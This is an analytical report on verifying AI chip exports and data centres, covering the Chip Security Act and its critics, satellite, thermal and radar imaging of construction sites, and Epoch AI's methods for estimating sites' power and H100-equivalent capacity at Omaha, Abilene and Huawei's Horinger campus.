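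The Chip Security Act may not put a location check on every chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) listed three acceptable methods: periodic audits, signal checks through a landmark server, and certifications by American-owned companies that keep secure control of their chips. If the final law leaves a similar choice, its effect will depend on how strict the Commerce Department's rules are, because exporters might well prefer signing a certificate to a signal check.

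The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The listed duties don't include inspecting data centres, so exporters would presumably do or pay for most of the checking. The office also expects costs to private companies to stay below $214 million a year, but this covers only what companies that don't need a licence would spend on supplying information, not the cost of adding security features to licensed exports.

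### Objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, argued in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might be unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could comply. According to Infobae's account of the interview, they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. Foster has an interest in telling the story this way, but independent experts also told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on its customers further weakens the association's claim, though nobody has shown that such checks work against determined smugglers at a scale of millions of chips.

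Nvidia also questioned the need for tracking. In October it described the diversion found by authorities and journalists as insignificant compared with the capacity China already had. That seems wrong, because even after a discount for doubtful claims, the cases on Epoch AI's list equal about an eighth of the capacity that Epoch estimates China imported legally or made itself.

Nvidia's other main objection is to a "kill switch", a feature that would let someone disable a chip remotely. In August 2025 it said that its chips had none and should not be required to have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, replies that the Act forbids such switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring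 a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year under which advanced chips would have to verify a licence before they could operate. Location reporting doesn't need a kill switch, but Nvidia has some reason to expect that lawmakers will ask for one later.

The Chinese government raised a related concern in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors, hidden ways for outsiders to get in. Supporters of location checks can answer that a timed reply reveals only a rough distance and that the check works only if the owner cooperates. A Chinese customer could also read the code of Nvidia's open-source program, but it would still have to trust an American company partly, because it could not read the proprietary firmware inside the chip.

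Some American security specialists also dislike the idea. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares it with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, which only one commercial phone ever used. The comparison is only partly fair, because Clipper was designed to let officials read private messages, while a signal check requires no access to a customer's data. But the owner must open a secure network to outside servers, and attackers could look for flaws in the software that responds to them. A data centre that stays offline for security could not answer a signal check. It would need something like the periodic audits that the U.S. House of Representatives draft also allowed, which would bring back the cost of sending inspectors.

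## What do satellite images show of a data centre under construction?

Satellite images show land being cleared, foundations being laid and cooling equipment being installed, which an owner has to do in the open even if they turn inspectors away and keep the site offline. Satellites can photograph this work without anyone's consent, whereas an aircraft needs access to the airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. The images are good evidence of how far construction has got but weaker evidence of what the building is for, and they can't show the chips inside.

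### What each resolution shows

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The free images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, have a resolution of 10 metres, so each pixel covers 100 square metres. The Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates, with a planned footprint of 100,000 square metres, would fill about 1,000 of these pixels. Cleared land and large roofs are visible at this resolution, but most of the equipment that identifies a data centre is too small to see. The table uses the 5.5-metre fans on the cooling towers at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, as an example.

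| Resolution | Width of a 5.5-metre fan | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Half a pixel | Cleared land, new buildings, finished roofs |
| 50 cm | 11 pixels | Substations, rows of generators, cooling towers |
| 30 cm | 18 pixels | The number of fans on most cooling units |

Some cooling equipment has much smaller fans. A fan one metre across would be two pixels wide at a resolution of 50 centimetres and about three at 30. Epoch AI counts fans to estimate a site's power, so it prefers images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or finer. FAS thinks the smallest fans become distinct only at resolutions better than 30 centimetres.

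### Price, timing and access

Sentinel-2 photographs the same place about every five days, so it is useful for dating the start of land clearing or the completion of a roof. But a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to FAS. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026, and at $1,000 an image, monthly images of every site would cost $900,000 a year. For the Omaha site, where land clearing began in November 2021, Epoch AI lists only five high-resolution images up to May 2026, or about one a year.

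Older images are easier to get than new ones, and Google Earth offers many of them free. FAS's study of Ajman relied on eight free images taken over 18 months, with a gap of more than five months between the first two. An analyst who needs an image from a particular week can pay a company to point a satellite at the site, but cloud may block the view, which is a serious limitation in tropical countries such as Malaysia.

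Image quality is no longer the main obstacle. Planet Labs, which sells satellite images, told German legislators in a lobbying submission that commercial images at 30 centimetres were already widely available in 2024. But a government that licenses a satellite can still restrict the sale of its images. In the United States, the Commerce Department regulates both imaging satellites and chip exports. A monitoring scheme that bought all its images from one country's companies could lose access to them during a dispute with that country.

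### Recognising a data centre

Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. Each is common on its own. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43% of US commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Far fewer buildings have all three on the scale an AI data centre needs.

Cooling equipment is the most informative of the three and the easiest to misidentify. Cooling towers look like rectangular blocks with a few very large fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with many small fans, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so they don't appear in satellite images. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers. The resulting power estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

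Some data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so missing fans don't prove that a building contains no AI chips. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, and its standard building has no visible fans. Epoch AI says that this building can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, though it expects the design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

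Backup generators, which stand in rows, have no fans on top, and this helps distinguish them from chillers. Gas turbines, which some sites use as their main power source, are larger and have round exhaust stacks. But a site without turbines may get all its electricity from a distant power station.

American substations are usually easy to recognise because they stand in the open, on grey concrete lots with transformers and metal frames. In China, a substation is often inside a rectangular building, and outgoing cables may be the only visible sign of it. FAS notes that operators in hot countries such as the UAE may also put substations indoors. An analyst who learned on American sites could easily overlook an indoor substation, or attribute a neighbouring factory's substation to the data centre.

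A building correctly identified as a data centre may not be used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity used by data centres. They think liquid cooling for the newest AI chips might look different from outside, but that a government could hide the difference fairly easily. Bitcoin mines also have large electrical yards and heavy cooling. To find out what a building is for, analysts usually need a permit, a company statement or someone who has been inside.

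### From bare ground to a working building

FAS divides construction into eight visible stages. Its images of Ajman, a 100 MW project by the Emirati builder Khazna, fit the first five:

| Stage | What the Ajman images show |
|---|---|
| Site clearing | Two fenced yards and some temporary storage units (3 May 2024) |
| Data hall planning | The outline of the site and the beginnings of a road (14 October 2024) |
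| Foundation work | Bare ground in the east (3 April 2025), then pale slabs over a dark base layer (28 May and 10 June) |
| Steel framing | Metal supports on the foundations, with the eastern end still exposed (22 August 2025) |
| Roofing | Much of the roof in place (13 November 2025) |

The remaining stages are cladding, the installation of cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning, when the operator tests the building and starts using it.

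The early images show that something is being built, but not what it is. In May 2024 Khazna had not announced the location, and the yards lay between a housing development and a power station, so an observer could reasonably have expected more houses. A data centre's most distinctive equipment arrives near the end of construction, when the owner has already spent much of the budget.

Before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to see from the foundations where the rows of racks will stand and estimate how many racks the hall will hold. At Ajman this was possible for a few months at most, because the slabs were laid in early summer and the roof went on in November. An analyst who began watching the site after that would have had to find older images.

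Commissioning is the hardest stage to detect in ordinary photographs, because a finished building looks much the same whether it is empty or full of working chips. Cars in the car park show that people are on site, but those people could be builders, security guards or engineers.

### Khazna's announcement at Ajman

Khazna's first announcement was accurate. It said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside the site's perimeter.

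The doubtful claim is Khazna's announcement on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Against it, FAS cites an image of unfinished foundations taken 18 days earlier, which alone leaves a small possibility that the work then moved very fast. The images from 28 May and 10 June are more conclusive, because they show builders still adding slabs weeks after the announcement. Unless Khazna meant some other structure, its statement was wrong by about four months.

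The images do not suggest that Khazna was trying to hide a delay. It had originally promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after breaking ground. By its April update, it was giving December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, which would make that phase 26 months long, within the 18 to 30 months that FAS considers normal for a data centre. A company that wanted people to believe the building was nearly ready would be unlikely to have announced such a late date.

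A very short schedule isn't necessarily false either. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of facility power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest figure is xAI's projection for Colossus 2, its second data centre in the Memphis area. Monthly images could show whether a builder is keeping to such a schedule, if the analyst knows what the site should look like by each date.

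Images can also show that work has slowed or stopped. Epoch AI observed a pause in the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for the power plant of one of OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite analysis suggests the site will miss its 2027 target. Images don't show whether the owner of a stalled site has run short of money, lost a permit or moved the project elsewhere.

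### Counting turbines at Colossus

The clearest case of overhead photography revealing apparently unpermitted equipment is at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. A photograph taken on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center on 31 March 2025 showed 35 gas turbines. As an environmental group, the Law Center had an interest in a high count, but anyone can check the number against the picture.

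FAS says xAI clearly violated its permits by having 20 more turbines than the 15 permitted. The photograph supports only part of that judgement, because it shows how many turbines were on the site on one day but not how many were running, which ones the permits covered, or whether the rules let a company keep temporary equipment there without a permit. Answering those questions would require operating records and the legal documents.

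FAS argues that a satellite image could have provided the same count, because the turbines' exhaust stacks are visible from orbit. It also treats the 12 turbines in the October 2025 image as proof that xAI had changed its behaviour. The image is good evidence that xAI had removed most of the original turbines, but a single image can't show that the company complied on other days.

A count of equipment at one address can also miss equipment that serves the data centre from elsewhere. xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to an Epoch AI note quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Anyone comparing Tennessee's permits with images of the Tennessee site would have missed the turbines.

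Analysts also used imagery of Colossus to extend what they knew from other sources. In July 2024 the Memphis utility marked two substations on a Google Earth picture, an existing one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. FAS later identified a third, about as large as the planned one, and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's figures, but it was not an independent test of the method, because the utility had announced the additional 150 MW five months before the satellite took the picture FAS used.

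### The planned data centres in Xinjiang

Journalists found detailed plans for data centres in western China but could confirm much less on the ground. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on proposals to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in desert data centres there. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* explains that Bloomberg worked from investment approvals, bidding papers and company disclosures, and that it also confirmed a construction site on the outskirts of Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang near the Gobi Desert.

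The documents supplied nearly everything else. According to The Decoder, they described plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai that would use H100 or H200 chips. One energy company, Nyocor, planned to start with 250 servers, or about 2,000 chips, and lease them to the Chinese AI firm Infinigence AI. Around 70% of the planned capacity was to go into one government-backed complex near Yiwu. The documents did not explain how anyone would get the chips.

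Bloomberg found no evidence that China had collected 115,000 of the chips, or that smaller numbers had gone to centralised sites. The companies and officials it contacted declined to comment. RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that American officials doubted that China could obtain so many. It also reports that Nvidia said smuggled products were a poor basis for large data centres, though Nvidia had an interest in playing down smuggling.

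The officials' doubts look weaker now. They knew of no smuggling network that could obtain more than 100,000 chips, but prosecutors in the later Supermicro case described a single front company whose orders contained about 80,000, by Epoch AI's estimate. This makes the Xinjiang plans more feasible, but it doesn't show that any of those chips went to Xinjiang.

Satellite images could test part of the plan. If 70% of the chips went to the complex near Yiwu, it would house about 80,000. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, so 80,000 would need nearly 100 MW. If the site still had no large substation or cooling equipment after several years, it could not be running that many chips. If the equipment did appear, the images would not show whether the hall held Nvidia's chips, Huawei's, or none yet. Nyocor's first phase would need only about 2.4 MW and could fit into an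 ordinary-looking building.

### Heim and Pilz's doubts

Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary of their view, it is hard to tell from above how many chips a building holds, what type they are and how much power they use. FAS agrees that satellites can't see chips, but says images provide an independent check on construction and allow broad estimates of capacity.

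Satellite images still don't show which type of chip a data centre contains. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI judged from images that the battery facility was complete and the turbines were connected. It then concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running, partly on the basis of earlier posts by Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive. The images made his claim more believable, but the type of chip had to come from another source. For many other sites, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

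The doubts about power have weakened since 2024, because analysts can now estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment. In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI first learned of most of the sites from announcements, news and other databases, so this growth mainly shows that images help analysts check and measure known sites.

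Nuclear inspectors use satellite images in a similar way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses them to assess what governments have declared and to plan inspections. An image of an undeclared building gives inspectors a reason to ask for access. But no treaty obliges the owner of an AI data centre to let inspectors in.

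### What heat and radar can add

Ordinary satellite images record reflected sunlight. Thermal infrared sensors record the heat surfaces give off, so they also work at night and may show whether equipment is running. They could help with monitoring commissioning, the stage that ordinary images show least well. They could also distinguish a hot gas turbine from an idle one, which mattered at Colossus. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because the chips produce so much heat.

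Many of the more specific claims come from SatVu, a London company that sells thermal images. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), the company claims that its images, which have a resolution of 3.5 metres, can show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before an announcement, and which parts of a site are active.

SatVu made these claims in January 2026, when it had no satellite in orbit. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the company's example picture came from an earlier satellite, HotSat-1, before its camera failed. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March. FAS expects its images to show useful details of data centres but leaves testing this to future research.

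SatVu's example is also an easy one. It shows an unnamed bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the town has a 700 MW mine, owned by Riot Platforms, that is considered the largest in the United States. SatVu says the picture distinguishes active areas from dormant ones, but it doesn't compare them with the operator's records or electricity readings. A better test would use thermal images to judge which parts of several data centres were running, then check those judgments against the centres' electricity meters.

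SatVu says a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, according to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026). The company also advertises monitoring in all weather, but its infrared images alone can't provide this because thick cloud blocks them.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) identifies another limit of HotSat-2, which records mid-wave infrared (about 3.7 to 5 micrometres). To measure the true surface temperature of the sea, analysts need two channels near 11 and 12 micrometres to correct for water vapour in the air. The paper deals with data centres on the seabed, where the water also spreads out the heat. On land, an analyst could compare two rows of chillers in the same picture without knowing their exact temperatures, but calculating how much power they were using would be much harder.

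Analysts already use drones with thermal cameras, which can get closer to a site than satellites. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone images to determine whether a site is operating and what equipment it has. SynMax, a company that sells data on construction projects, flew thermal drones over two data-centre campuses in Ashburn, Virginia, in December 2025. It says it changed the recorded status of projects where the heat readings disagreed with its earlier assessment. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it suggests thermal images can correct errors in satellite-based construction records. Drones need permission to fly, so they are little use for monitoring a site that a hostile government wants to hide.

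Radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echoes, so they can work at night and through cloud. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* says that both optical and radar images could detect the construction and transport activity around an underwater data centre. A large building site on land should be easier to see. FAS lists radar among the sensors that researchers have yet to assess for tracking data centres. The most obvious use for radar would be in places such as Johor, where it could show that a building had gone up during weeks of cloud. Radar doesn't measure heat, so an analyst would still need thermal images or other evidence to tell whether the finished building was in use.

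## How is a data centre's computing capacity estimated from outside?

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment has to be roughly in proportion to its computing equipment. Epoch AI uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it can remove. From that, it estimates the building's IT power, then how many chips that power could run, and then their capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). The power estimates are usually within about 40% of the true figure. The capacity estimates are less certain, because satellite images can't show which chips are inside, and some chips do far more calculations per watt than others.

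### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI starts by identifying the type of cooling unit. It then predicts the unit's capacity with a statistical model, which it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses features that an analyst can see from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers need separate models, since a tower evaporates water and so removes much more heat with each fan. The next two steps are simple:

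IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment must also remove. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Peak PUE is the same ratio for the site's maximum capacity, and tends to be a little higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. If a building had 20 chillers that could each remove 6 MW of heat, and the cooling overhead were 1.2, its IT power would be 100 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site would draw 140 MW.

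Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.4, or 1.2 for hyperscalers, whose sites tend to be more efficient. It adjusts the figure when it has evidence about a particular site, such as a reliance on air cooling, which is less efficient than evaporative cooling.

### The check at Omaha

Epoch AI compared its cooling model with an official figure for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI's close-up of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, for which it reports a modelled total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. At the standard conversion of 4,396 watts of heat removed for every 3 gallons a minute, this flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, which differs from the model's result by less than 1%.

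But the official figure covers two buildings. The *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), the draft document from Nebraska's environmental regulator (NDEE) that contains the figure, lists seven cooling towers for each building. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons a minute. The 144,480 gallons a minute is the total for all 28 cells, so one building's towers would remove only about 106 MW of heat.

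Epoch AI's own database supports the lower figure, since *Google Omaha* (2026) gives each building 79 MW of IT power. A cooling capacity of 210.5 MW would imply at least 175 MW of IT power, even with a cooling overhead as high as the peak PUE of 1.2. The lower capacity of 106 MW fits much better, especially if one of the seven towers is a spare. Epoch AI most likely ran the model for all 14 towers and then captioned the result as if it covered only the building in the picture. In that case the model passed the test, but anyone who relied on the caption would overestimate the building's cooling capacity by a factor of two.

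The backup generators support the same conclusion. NDEE lists 81 large diesel generators for the two buildings and how fast each can burn fuel. If they turned 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, which is typical for engines of this size, they would supply about 236 MW. That is enough for two buildings with 79 MW of IT power each, which would need about 190 MW in total, but not for two with 175 MW each, which would need 420 MW.

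Even the official figure has to be converted to heat, and the standard conversion assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower. If it cooled by more, the same flow would remove more heat.

### How accurate are the power estimates?

Epoch AI knew the cooling capacity in two cases, apparently including Omaha, and calls its estimates near-perfect in both. In other cases, it compared the model's results with less certain values, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips. The results were between 77% and 118% of those values.

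These results are less impressive than they look, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the reference data after an earlier version had produced larger errors. For new sites, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure should be between about 71 and 140 MW four times in five. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that errors of a factor of two are possible, since the same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

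If an owner declares a site of 100 MW, an estimate of 125 MW would be no reason for suspicion, but one of 250 MW would be, provided the analyst had identified the cooling equipment correctly.

Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors than the model itself. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for one building. Air-cooled condensers don't evaporate water, so each of their fans removes far less heat than a cooling tower's fan. Epoch AI (2026) now projects that the whole campus will have about 2.3 GW of IT power when Microsoft finishes it in 2028, so the mistaken figure for one building was about two-thirds of the projected total for the site.

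The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, because they have no obvious fans outside. This is a serious gap because Epoch AI projects that New Carlisle, a site it lists under both Anthropic and Amazon, will have 1.9 GW of IT power by 2028, more than any other planned site it tracks except Fairwater. When the cooling isn't visible, an analyst has to estimate power from generators, substations, documents or the company's own statements.

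### What permits and company statements add

In the United States, the most useful document is often an air-quality permit, which data centres normally need because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit shows how many generators the owner plans to install and how powerful they are. Many owners install enough to run the whole site at its peak, so their combined power is a rough guide to facility power. This guide is becoming less reliable because owners of the largest AI data centres increasingly install much less backup than the site would need at its peak.

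Permits can also reveal plans years in advance. In March 2023, a year before the first Omaha building began operating, Nebraska issued a construction permit for 176 large generators at the site. The first two buildings have 81 in total, so 176 would be enough for a little over four buildings of the same design. Epoch AI expects five, based on how much land Google has cleared. Permit applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. For Crusoe's Goodnight site in Texas, Epoch AI also found a tax agreement useful. But builders change their plans, so a permit is weaker evidence of what exists today than a recent image of the equipment.

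A permit may be missing for reasons other than concealment. *Air Permitting for Data Centers*, a presentation by the engineering consultancy Ramboll, explains that many US states have historically exempted emergency engines and paid little attention to cooling towers. States are now tightening their rules, partly because developers want permits for hundreds of 3 MW engines at once. Local governments also differ in how much they publish online.

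Utility filings show how much electricity a developer has requested. For Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, Epoch AI used an application by the power company Entergy and a notice from the regional grid operator, MISO, about a substation for a 1.8 GW load. Meta says Hyperion will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the Holly Ridge site alone will do so, and projects 1.6 GW of IT power there in 2028. The filings help check the company's claim, though they can't rule out a later expansion or a second site. They are also poor evidence of present capacity. In Epoch AI's timeline, new power stations for the load are in service by December 2026, when the data centre is still not operating.

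Company documents can be more specific. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave both the power capacity and the number of GPUs for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI and Oracle use. Epoch AI has six sources on Abilene's facility power. Some report it directly, and others allow it to be estimated from the cooling or chip model. The results range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

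The highest of the six estimates is 37% above the lowest. That is fairly close agreement for methods based on such different evidence, and it makes an error of a factor of two very unlikely. But the sources may not be fully independent, because one company can supply both the power figure and the chip count an analyst uses to check it. The choice of 147 MW is also a judgement, and the midpoint of the range would be about 165 MW, or 12% more.

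### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI calculates the number of chips from IT power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Multiplying the two overheads gives about 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 racks, and Epoch AI uses the same factor for other companies' servers.

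At Abilene, a building with 147 MW of facility power would have 105 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Nvidia rates the B200 chips in these racks at up to 1,200 watts each, which comes to about 2.1 kW with both overheads. One building could therefore run about 50,000 of them. The 400,000 chips that Oracle reportedly planned to buy would fill eight such buildings, so an analyst could test that report by counting the buildings.

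The last step compares the chips with the H100:

H100e = number of chips × operations per second of each chip ÷ 1.979 quadrillion

The divisor is the H100's peak speed in calculations with 8-bit numbers, the format that most developers of leading models use for training, as far as Epoch AI knows. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice this speed, but the chip reaches that only when it can skip some of the calculations, so Epoch AI halves the listed figure. Halving the figure for only one of the two chips being compared would make the result wrong by a factor of two. A B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a full building at Abilene would hold roughly 126,000 H100e.

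Estimating capacity this way requires knowing the type of chip. When Epoch AI has to infer the type from the owner's purchases, it assumes that chips enter use about three months after they are sold. For a Google data centre operating in early 2026, it assumes a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. Epoch AI's purchase figures are also estimates, so any error in them carries over to the estimate for the data centre.

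The Omaha site shows how much the choice of chip matters. Epoch AI gives every building there the same IT power, but assumes newer chips in each:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
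| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first with no more power. An observer who measured only electricity would miss most of that growth. Google could also replace the chips in the first building with newer ones, and the cooling towers might look the same afterwards.

Epoch AI's current total for Omaha is 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power. More than half of that capacity is in Building 3, whose opening date Epoch AI estimated from an image taken six weeks before that date, which showed little work left. If engineers are still installing the servers there, the site's capacity is only the 88,000 H100e in the other two buildings. That figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's *satellite explorer* gives 108,000 H100e, nearly a quarter more, for the same two buildings and 158 MW.

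### Horinger, a site with few public permits

Chinese sites are harder to assess because analysts have fewer documents. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, Huawei's own documents and estimates of its chip sales. Epoch AI lists no regulatory filings for Horinger, though the evidence for Omaha included some.

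The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Counting buildings would have greatly overestimated its AI capacity, because the northern zone has far less cooling than the others. One building there has three cooling towers and several small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. Nothing there had changed for at least six months. Cottier and Bye excluded this zone because buildings with so little cooling are unlikely to contain many AI servers. For the four finished buildings with dense cooling, the model gives 286 MW of IT power.

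The next step was to find out whether the buildings were in use. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" around them. A satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also cites parked cars as supporting evidence that one building is operating. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. For the fourth, Epoch AI found a local government notice that the owner had filed for completion in September. It added three months for installing the servers and estimated an opening date in late December.

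Vapour and turning fans are much better evidence that a building is operating than a finished roof, but they don't show how many racks are full. Epoch AI multiplies the buildings' power capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district, the Horinger New Area. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings from 286 to 216 MW, of which the three working buildings account for 170 MW. Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller or emptier than others in the district. If every rack in the three working buildings were full, their capacity would be about a third higher than Epoch AI's estimate.

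Epoch AI also checked the cooling estimate against the electrical equipment. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the check gave 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators, both within about 20% of the cooling model's 286 MW. But if 304 MW is the substation's total output, it must also cover cooling and losses. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 286 MW of IT power would need 343 MW, more than the substation could deliver. The reduced figure of 216 MW would need only 259 MW, so the substation fits the lower estimate better.

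To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installed the chips it was selling four months earlier. The three working buildings would then contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They consider this plausible because it would use only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026. This is a weak check, because an estimate several times as high would also fit within Huawei's sales.

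Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with 840 at Omaha. An analyst who applied the Omaha ratio to Horinger would get about 143,000 H100e, 76% more than Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia's B200 provides about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, more than either site's average, so the three working buildings at Horinger would have about 200,000 H100e on the same power if they held B200s.

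There is little reason to expect American chips at Huawei's own campus, but assuming 910Cs is riskier at another large site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the site has 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, assuming the chips are 910Cs, and says only that they are "possibly" owned and used by the Chinese technology company ByteDance. With B200s, the same power would support about 265,000 H100e. A power estimate therefore can't show whether a Chinese data centre runs lawful domestic chips or smuggled American ones, and an analyst who guesses wrong will also misjudge its capacity by about a factor of two.

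The comparison with the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is much more reliable. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Even at the top of the interval for Horinger, the share would be only about an eighth.

H100-equivalents compare chips only by peak arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and software. Epoch AI expects Huawei's next building at Horinger to use newer Ascend 950DT chips, yet it projects only 37,000 more H100e from 135 MW. That is 274 per megawatt, less than in the buildings full of 910Cs. If the newer chips have faster memory, they could still be better for some work, but the H100e figures would not show it.

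### Who uses the chips, and for what?

Even a perfect estimate of capacity wouldn't show who is using the data centre. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, and often keep site details secret. Epoch AI's September 2026 entry for Omaha marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user, but Epoch AI's satellite explorer lists it as the user without that warning.

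Legal documents may not name a data centre's owner. NDEE identifies the operator at Omaha as Westwood Solutions LLC and doesn't mention Google. Large companies commonly build through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, so an unknown company on a permit is weak evidence that anyone is hiding a data centre. An analyst has to use other records to connect the subsidiary to its parent.

The purpose of the computing is even harder to establish. Huawei's documents indicate that Horinger has servers designed mainly for large AI models, which supports the view that much of the campus is for AI. But the servers can both train models and run finished ones, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different customers. Cooling towers don't help distinguish training from running models, because they have to remove the chips' heat in either case.

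These limits matter for the American rule on remote access, which can require a licence when a restricted company rents the equivalent of about 750 H100s. That is less than 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI's two published figures for the first two buildings at Omaha differ by 20,000 H100e, more than 26 times the threshold.

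## How large a data centre could stay hidden?

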